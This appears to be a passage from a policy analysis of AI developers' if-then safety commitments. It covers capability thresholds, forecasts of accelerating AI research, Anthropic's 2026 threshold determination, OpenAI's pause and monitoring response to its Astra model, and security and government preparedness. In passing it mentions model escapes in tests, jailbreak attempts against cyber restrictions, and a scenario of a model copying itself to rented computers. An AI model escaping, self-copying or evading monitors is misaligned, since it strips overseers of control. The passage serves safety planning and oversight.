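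The early thresholds can use precursor capabilities, which are simpler abilities that a dangerous one depends on. In May 2025, Anthropic's precursor for AI research was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do these, Anthropic would begin testing whether it could do a researcher's whole job, and the company aimed to be at or near its ASL-3 security standard by then. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement works similarly. A model reaches that threshold when it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant would. By then, OpenAI wanted to have made significant progress on the security and safety research that its Critical threshold would require.

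A precursor's usefulness depends on whether the dangerous ability can appear without it. If it can't, a model that fails the precursor test also lacks the dangerous ability, and the developer can skip the harder test. Anthropic used its software checkpoint this way. If the precursor usually but not always comes first, a model may gain the dangerous ability without warning. For example, a model that can't carry out long software projects on its own might still suggest a research idea that speeds up other systems. A developer can reduce this risk by watching several precursors, but each one adds some false alarms.

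OpenAI's 2023 framework rated the ability to help an expert develop a new but weak biological or chemical threat as High, partly because it could be an early sign of the ability to develop catastrophic ones. However, the gap between the two abilities is unknown. Developers can use a precursor to predict the order in which abilities are likely to appear, but they need a separate estimate of the time between them.

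Different thresholds can also call for different actions. A developer might have to inform a government when a model reaches the lowest one, start building safeguards at the next, and stop training at the highest. The gap between the reporting and pausing thresholds then gives people outside the company time to prepare, and should be as long as their response time. If officials need nine months to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, and tests happen every three months, the reporting threshold would have to be 12 months, or 3.3 doublings, below the pausing threshold. Time allowed for writing the report takes up some of this preparation time. Anthropic allows 30 days for its analysis of an internal model, in which task length would grow by about 20% at METR's latest rate.

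Anthropic's current policy allows for such a system. The company says it may be sensible to supplement its threshold for automated research with earlier or more easily measured ones that require less demanding safeguards.

### Are numerical buffers falsely precise?

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. It also found that specific methods went out of date as research advanced. A precise figure could mislead people into thinking somebody had measured the distance to danger. It could also encourage a company to aim for the number, for instance by choosing tests that make its models look far from the threshold.

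Uncertainty about the right size is a reason to make the buffer larger. A developer that replaces the number with a phrase such as "sufficiently far" is still assuming a buffer of some size. If it tests every six months and takes a month to decide, it is relying on models staying below the threshold for those seven months. At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of 3.8 in that time.

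Vague wording is also harder to check. Anthropic's first policy contained a deadline and a number, so the company could report that it was three days late and had not established the buffer. Outsiders can still check whether a Risk Report comes out within six months of the last one, but they can't easily check whether a model is far enough from a threshold when the policy doesn't define the distance. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in its current policy: companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

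Outside review could make up for some of this. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year, but only on whether it followed its procedures. It must get an outside opinion on a Risk Report's reasoning if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request such an opinion. Reviewers would find a stated estimate, such as "between three and ten times below the threshold", easier to challenge than a general assurance.

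The developer can be honest about its estimate by giving a range and the reasons for it, as nuclear engineers do when they have too little data. It can then compare each forecast with what happened. Suppose it predicts at every test a 90% chance that task length will grow by less than a factor of four before the next test. If growth is fourfold or more in three of ten rounds, the forecasts are probably too optimistic, since correct 90% forecasts would fail at least that often only about 7% of the time. Ten rounds take five years at six-month intervals and two and a half at three-month intervals. Forecasts for several abilities would provide evidence sooner, although one breakthrough could make many of them wrong at once.

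## Can a forecast take the place of an observed warning sign?

A developer that tracks its forecasts can also let them trigger safeguards, so that a commitment takes effect once the developer expects a dangerous ability, even if no test has found it yet. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed this for some safeguards, and Anthropic's current policy allows it for the automation of AI research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models.

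### Evidence that arrives after the change

Waiting for an observed sign is risky when the danger is the speed of AI progress, because a change in that speed takes time to detect. In Anthropic's illustration, growth is normally ninefold a year, and doubling the rate of progress makes it 81-fold, because a company makes two normal years' progress in one.

Suppose the rate doubles on 1 January. By the end of the month, effective computing power has grown by 44% instead of 20%, a difference that noise in the test scores could easily hide. If the company finishes a model every four months and its analysts want to see three models on the new trend, they have to wait until the end of December. By then the 81-fold growth has already happened.

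Benchmarks also show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The tests are getting less informative too. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities in this area are becoming harder to measure.

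A forecast can use earlier evidence, such as how much AI speeds up individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how that relates to overall progress. If computing power keeps tripling each year, 81-fold growth requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency, or three years' worth of the normal tripling. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If people and computing power matter equally, efficiency progress rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work nine times as fast. With u as the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, and the growth rates in Anthropic's illustration,

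acceleration = (1 + √u) / 2.

In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much the company's Mythos Preview model multiplied their output. The Decoder reports a median answer of four, which the formula converts to an acceleration of 1.5. By October, staff in informal polls estimated that the best internal model multiplied their output by about 12, which gives 2.2. Anthropic thought the March figure was somewhat too high. If the October figure was also too high and the true one was 6, the acceleration was 1.7. Cotra makes a further allowance for good ideas getting harder to find, which the formula leaves out. Such estimates can show early that research is speeding up, but they can't settle whether the rate has doubled.

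### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Under the July 2026 policy, a company's models can meet this threshold by being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it if it comes to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, compared with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because by the formula above that would speed up progress by only about 20%.

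In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the case for this inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since, but recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

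In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

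METR worked out from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which they call an early warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

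In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR's later benchmark estimate had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain, and equally likely to be too high or too low, there was a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. The policy doesn't define how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" it. With the same uncertainty, a company that wanted to act on a 10% chance of a doubling would have to act once its central estimate reached about 1.6.

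METR published a wider investigation on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives more of the figures:

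| METR's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Acceleration on Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | about 80%, very uncertain |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports two METR findings that bear on the policy's conditions. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

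Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, which may include a slow stretch, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period. If progress in the fastest period was 1.2 times the average, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

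### Three versions of a prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus, and the company's position changed within about two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
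| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model and the amendment covers the company's future progress. In the second amendment, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

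If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, its determination came at least 118 days late. Effective computing power would have grown about fourfold in that time at the doubled rate in Anthropic's illustration. If the company still had not crossed the threshold by November, the clause about expectations gave it some lead time. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

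It was also unclear at first what meeting the threshold implied, and Anthropic was still evaluating this in the second amendment. Its plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development and closer study of its models' behaviour. Nine days after that amendment, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of its policy.

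### How accurate AI forecasts have been

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

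Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's earlier essay, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests one way a forecast can come out too low. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, growth in the leading companies' combined revenue increased from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. A forecaster who assumed the total would keep growing at its past rate would have guessed too low, even if each company had grown at a steady rate.

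Forecasts of the acceleration were also too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

All these errors come from one period in which progress sped up, so they aren't independent. A forecaster who was surprised by the acceleration would have been wrong about mathematics, revenue and research speed at once. These errors show that a developer shouldn't treat outside forecasts as cautious, but they don't prove that the next error will be in the same direction.

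Researchers have also tried to predict particular abilities before they appear. While training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on a set of programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was accurate, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On another test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

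Abilities that small models lack altogether are harder to predict. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task to estimate when ordinary models would begin to succeed at it. In some cases, they correctly predicted this for models with up to four times as much computing power. In Anthropic's illustration, effective computing power grows fourfold in 7.6 months at the normal rate, but in only 3.8 months if progress doubles in speed. The method would therefore give less notice when a developer most needed it. The predictions also concerned ordinary language and mathematics tests, which are much easier to score than a dangerous ability.

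Companies' short-range forecasts about their own models look better. Three times in 2025, Anthropic or OpenAI warned that a coming model might cross a threshold, and each time, within three months, the company treated a model as having crossed it. But each company decided whether its own forecast had come true.

### What a slow forecast does to the late rate

Suppose a developer needs four months to get safeguards working and starts when its forecast gives just enough time for a 5% late rate. Under the narrow and wide spreads used earlier, that means starting when the forecast median is 5.6 or 14.9 months away. Now let the true median time be b times the forecast one. The late rate becomes

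Φ( −1.645 − ln(b)/σ ).

| True median time as a multiple of the forecast (b) | Late rate with σ = 0.2 | Late rate with σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | under 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 22% |

The row for 0.6 is realistic because models reached a 27-hour time horizon in 20 months, about 0.6 of the 33 months that METR's earlier doubling rate implied.

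Bias does the most damage to a developer that believes its forecasts are precise. Under the narrow spread, the developer leaves only 1.6 months more than it needs, so a 40% error makes it late most of the time. Under the wide spread, it has already left room for large errors. If forecasts have recently been wrong by 40%, a spread of 0.2 is much too narrow, even if the forecaster's model implies it.

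The developer could correct for the bias by multiplying its forecast times by 0.6. Under the wide spread, it would then start work when the original forecast time was about 25 months instead of 15. If forecasters had already removed the bias, this correction would start the work ten months too soon and lower the late rate to about 1%. For a catastrophic harm, starting too early is usually better than starting too late.

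### Forecasts built on secret data

A forecast needs information about future models, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered its forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Public models don't supply the missing information. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could have mistaken the acceleration for a single jump, and that the trend becomes clear only when internal models are included.

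Secrecy matters more because companies can gain from skewing their forecasts in either direction. A low forecast postpones expensive safeguards and makes a company look less dangerous, while a high one can attract investors. People accused Anthropic of both within a week. On 28 October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down the danger quite a lot. After the first amendment, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) noted that sceptics would see the talk of imminent self-improvement as promotion, since a prospectus is also meant to sell shares.

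Reviewers inside the company can check things that the public can't. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. It also proposes publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

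The terms of such reviews affect how much readers can learn from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact the text or veto publication of an October review of another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions. For the November reports, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers could at least see where the public case was incomplete.

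Companies can also register forecasts in advance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier. If a forecast is too sensitive to publish, the company can give it to an outside body or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the document. It can release the forecast a year later, when competitors have less use for it. The outside body has to count the forecasts each company registers, or a company could register several conflicting ones and reveal only the best. Registration gives people a record to check before they trust the company's next forecast, though it doesn't help them judge a decision at the time it is made.

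A suitable scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a company that cares about its record. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company privately sees a 60% chance that its rate of progress will double within six months:

| Probability it states | Score if the rate doubles | Score if it does not | Expected score |
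|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

However, a bad score is a weak deterrent when a share sale worth billions is at stake. Outside forecasters have less at stake, but the most independent groups in Todd's results were also the least accurate, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. Forecasters with access to internal data and no financial interest in the company would avoid both problems. METR came close to this in the autumn, though Anthropic still controlled what METR could see and publish.

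### Forecasts as an additional trigger

A company has less to gain from a low forecast if forecasts can add triggers but can't override observed ones. Under Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule, an observed doubling meets the threshold whatever the company had forecast. A low forecast then leaves the public no worse protected than it would be under a rule without forecasts, as long as nobody relaxes the tests because of the forecast.

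The benefit of adding a forecast to an observed trigger depends on using different evidence. Suppose the trigger gives enough notice in 60% of cases and the forecast in 50%. If they fail independently, at least one gives enough notice in 80% of cases. If the forecast works only when the trigger does, the figure stays at 60%. A forecast that only extends the company's benchmark scores will miss the same surprises as the company's tests, while one that uses researchers' speed or unpublished training results may catch some of them.

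The combination also produces more false alarms. If the observed trigger gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet periods and the forecast in 15%, a developer that responds to either will respond needlessly in up to 20% of them. Unnecessary safeguards cost money and may slow useful work. Safeguards that prevent the predicted harm may also make a correct forecast look wrong.

Setting an end date limits how long a mistaken forecast can keep extra safeguards in place. For example, a company might forecast that its rate of progress will double by the end of June, and plan to drop the extra safeguards in September unless new evidence supports the forecast. It shouldn't drop them at the end of June just because its tests haven't yet confirmed the doubling, since it relied on a forecast precisely because such confirmation comes late. Anthropic's November determination has no public end date, so outsiders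 can't tell when it would count as a false alarm.

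## What should the response plan contain if there may be too little time to respond?

Even a developer that uses forecasts as well as tests will sometimes learn of a danger too late to build its safeguards. Its response plan therefore has to separate the work that can wait for a warning sign from the work that can't. The six completed AI intervals offer a rough guide. If lead times follow a lognormal distribution with the same median (83 days) and spread (0.94), and the developer starts work on the day the sign appears, the late rates are:

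| Safeguard | Response time | Late rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing an experiment or training run | up to a day | under 0.1% |
| Isolating research systems and extending monitoring | 2–8 weeks | 3–34% |
| Building new filters | 4 months | 65% |
| Switching on security against states, after years of preparation | 6 months | 80% |
| Basic measures against theft of the weights | 1 year | 94% |
| Security against the most capable states, from the beginning | 5 years | over 99.9% |

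The first two response times come from OpenAI's experience with its Astra model in the summer of 2026. The four months for filters is the illustrative figure used earlier, and the last three rows come from security research. "Late" means after a model reaches the threshold that the sign pointed to.

A sign that gives three months' notice can trigger a pause and better isolation. It can trigger filters only if much of the work is already done, as it was when Anthropic activated its stronger protections 87 days after its warning in 2025. Work on security against states has to begin before any sign appears. Suppose the capability threshold is a task length of 200 hours, and task length doubles every 3.6 months. A sign that gives five years' notice would have to be set at tasks that take a person seven seconds. Even at the older doubling time of seven months, it would have to be set at tasks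 that take about half an hour.

### Security that takes years

The research organisation RAND (2024) defines five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and company insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, and Level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations too. A speaker in the talk *Security* estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3.

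Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), who introduced these levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, judged that companies could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. The measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years, partly because the hardware would first have to be developed.

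The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what the highest levels require. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, security alone is not enough however early the warning comes, and a developer has to decide whether to train the model at all.

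Partly finished security may also give little protection. Nevo and colleagues count about 38 ways to attack, and a thief can usually succeed if the defences are weak against any one of them. The response time is therefore the time until the last part is ready. If a security programme has five parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being ready by the deadline, the chance that all five are ready is 59%.

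A cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to shorten the response by doing the slow work in advance. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to activate Level 5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and buying hardware. Security features in chips, for example, take years to develop, so an AI company has to influence the manufacturer during the chip's design.

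Six months is still longer than four of the six completed AI intervals. At the current doubling time, task length grows about threefold in six months, so the decision to activate needs its own early trigger. Six months is also a goal, and nobody has yet shown that it can be met. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether any encrypted long-distance connection would be safe from a state.

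One of the draft's measures, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, would lengthen the lead time by slowing a thief who had got past every other defense. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months, which gives the company time to notice. The limit also obstructs legitimate work, since large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

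Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes as a fallback a small government-backed facility that could take in a model if its developer discovered only after training that it needed this level of protection. The facility could run models but not train large new ones. Full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Protecting the weights may not be enough, because a state could steal the methods used to make them. Some measures against such theft could also take years to prepare, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues.

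Smaller companies might also have to stop their research to build the safeguards. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes a conversation about developers with fewer than 30 employees, which might have to put the entire team to work on security. Painter has also seen if-then commitments push companies to hire security and safety staff earlier, which is the kind of pressure Karnofsky hoped they would create.

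### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the most detailed public example of a company responding under time pressure. It followed two separate triggers, the Hugging Face break-in in July and the test results in August:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access; paused some training for two weeks |
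| Early August | Staff said at a security conference that testing had slowed while the company improved its security |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra; paused work on the model that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Reported that the two-week pause had happened, but that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
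| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for good results. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, including some versions of Astra. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls before restarting the large one.

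OpenAI resumed work in stages. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then examined each research task separately. On 18 August a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting to move to the new systems, and safety research had priority. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating two weeks later, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

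The new monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

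By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. A one-hour response would be a large improvement, but only for activity that the detectors notice. The monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

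OpenAI had prepared some of this response beforehand. Its framework already defined Critical and required safeguards during development at that level, so nobody had to negotiate the principle in August. The company had also strengthened its protections against misuse with each launch since February, and had monitored some internal agents and its main reinforcement learning runs. Its 7 August announcement cites the precautions it took over biology in June 2025 as a precedent.

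OpenAI had prepared much less for containing its own models. Its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools, and it had to redesign parts of its research network while work was on hold. It also raised its standards for evidence that a model was behaving as intended, and acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided. These safeguards determined when training could restart.

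The plan worked partly because OpenAI had not released Astra. OpenAI could stop its own experiments, but it could not have recalled stolen weights. It also had earlier safeguards to build on. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. At Astra's rate, someone making ten independent attempts would still get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time, which is a reason to have further layers of protection. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring, and it first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

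The sequence leaves some doubt about who decides when a pause may end. OpenAI restarted the large run, then four days later announced the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It had set the restart conditions itself, after the pause began. Conditions written beforehand would have let outsiders judge whether the company had met them.

Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Better standing safeguards should make pauses rarer, but Anthropic has described escapes in its own tests too, so it still needs a way to stop quickly.

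### Starting each action ahead of need

Some flood safeguards take even longer to put in place. London needed a barrier across the Thames after the North Sea flood of 1953, but construction began only in 1974, and the barrier went into operation in 1982. If planners wait until the barrier is no longer adequate before starting on a replacement, they will be decades late.

The Environment Agency's 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out several possible sequences of work. Officials monitor sea level and other conditions, and can bring an action forward or postpone it. Under the 2023 update, they must decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, and have the new or upgraded barrier in place by 2070. The update also brought the deadline for raising upstream defences forward by 15 years, to 2050.

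Adaptive planning gives each action its own trigger, set early enough to finish the action by the time it is needed. Planners calculate each trigger the same way as a fuel tank's alarm, but one plan contains many triggers. They may need to reserve land decades before they know whether to build on it, while they can order temporary barriers much later. They can also postpone the most expensive decisions without losing the ability to carry them out.

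When the rate of change is uncertain, a plan has to balance the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flood defence will be inadequate once the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and that replacing it takes 30 years. After the trigger, the sea will rise at a constant but unknown rate. That rate has a lognormal distribution with a median of 8 millimetres a year, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4.

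| Rise that triggers the work | Chance of finishing too late | Chance of finishing over 20 years early |
|---|---|---|
| 26 cm | 50% | 10% |
| 15 cm | 17% | 37% |
| 5 cm | 6% | 62% |

At the median rate, the sea rises 24 centimetres in 30 years, so a trigger at 26 centimetres would be exactly on time, but it has a 50% chance of being late. Lowering that chance to 6% means the work will probably finish more than 20 years before anybody needs it. Planners can limit the waste by designing the replacement and securing the site at 5 centimetres, then waiting for further measurements before paying for construction.

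The SL5 Task Force's approach is similar. A company prepares buildings, chips and staff without yet accepting all the restrictions of Level 5, and activates them later. If the whole job takes five years and activation takes six months, the company must do four and a half years of work before deciding to activate. AI developers also have to revise their plans far more often than flood planners do, because task length grows tenfold in a year at the current doubling time.

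### What governments would have to prepare

A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't order a cloud company to shut down somebody else's copy. Governments therefore need response plans too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes planning around what a government must be able to do, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

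A plan built for one predicted crisis can fail when a related one arrives. Influenza topped Britain's national list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. An ability to trace infections or set up emergency care would be useful in more of the possible crises.

Mengesha and colleagues consider four kinds of AI crisis: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and dangerous concentration of power. For each, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis intentionally, and write scenarios for all eight combinations. They then list 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with its target, such as containing an AI model or the computing power it runs on.

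For each scenario, raters ask whether a capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also assess how well it would work and what side effects it would have. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, for example, raters would have to establish who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

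So far, the research team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that in the vast majority of cases the government could not use the capability in time without preparing it first. It also judged the government less prepared for loss of control and concentration of power than for biological threats and cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more at short notice.

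In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each has an independent 90% chance of being ready, there is only a 28% chance that all 12 will be. A government that invests heavily in two or three of them may still be unable to respond.

The order of priorities also depends on the goal. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules. Under a rule that counted only actions able to stop the crisis, getting institutions to act together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%. The plan therefore needs to include someone who can shut the system down, as well as coordination.

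Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves. When several scenarios fitted a category, they chose the more severe one, which probably made governments look less prepared. The pilot provides stronger evidence that officials can carry out such an assessment than it does about what they would find. Still, it suggests that if-then commitments should also ensure that governments know, for each trigger, who will act, with what powers and how quickly.

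### Four ways to respond in time

A response plan can use standing safeguards, precautionary activation, a reversible pause or staged responses. To compare them, suppose a developer needs 25 days to confirm a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra, and 95 days to build a safeguard. Lead times again follow the distribution fitted to the six completed AI intervals.

| Plan | Warning needed | Late rate |
|---|---|---|
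| Confirm the danger, then build | 120 days | 65% |
| Start as soon as the danger can't be ruled out | 95 days | 56% |
| Start then, and pause the model's progress for 60 days | 35 days | 18% |
| Start then, with 80 days of the work already done | 15 days | 3% |
| Start then, but restrict access within a week | 7 days for the restriction, 95 for the safeguard | under 1% for the restriction, 56% for the safeguard |
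| Keep a suitable safeguard in place at all times | none | 0% for harms it prevents |

Precautionary activation means applying protections when a developer can't rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. It removes the 25 days spent confirming the danger, but that makes little difference if the protection doesn't exist yet. The rule should therefore be combined with advance preparation, which reduces the rate of late responses much more.

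A precautionary safeguard may also become permanent, since developers find it increasingly hard to show that a model is below a threshold. Painter gave an early example in February 2025. METR had designed research tasks that take experts eight hours, and models were already doing about as well as people did in their first two hours. Once tests can no longer show that a model is safe, the condition "cannot rule out" is always met and the safeguard stays in place. Painter suggests that companies may need other triggers, such as how people use the models or reports of incidents.

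A reversible pause extends the lead time of the developer's own model. The developer gains the full 60 days in the table only if nobody else creates the danger in the meantime. A pause also needs a stated purpose and a test for restarting, because a developer that only pauses for 60 days will still have an unfinished safeguard at the end. OpenAI at least had specific work to complete during its pause.

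Staged responses are useful when a developer can do something helpful quickly but the full solution takes longer. The developer might first restrict a model's tools, then move the model to an isolated network, and finally improve its training. Staging gives early protection with modest disruption, but people may treat the first stage as enough.

When the lead time is zero, the only safeguards that work are those already in place, like the capital that regulators now require banks to hold in normal times. Monitoring internal agents is a good choice of standing safeguard because it can catch several kinds of harmful action. But a standing safeguard can fail to cover the place where it is needed, as OpenAI's product protections did at the time of the break-in. A plan should list where each safeguard operates as well as what it is meant to stop.

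### Does a pause buy enough time?

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines this question with a mathematical model. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI can automate all software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

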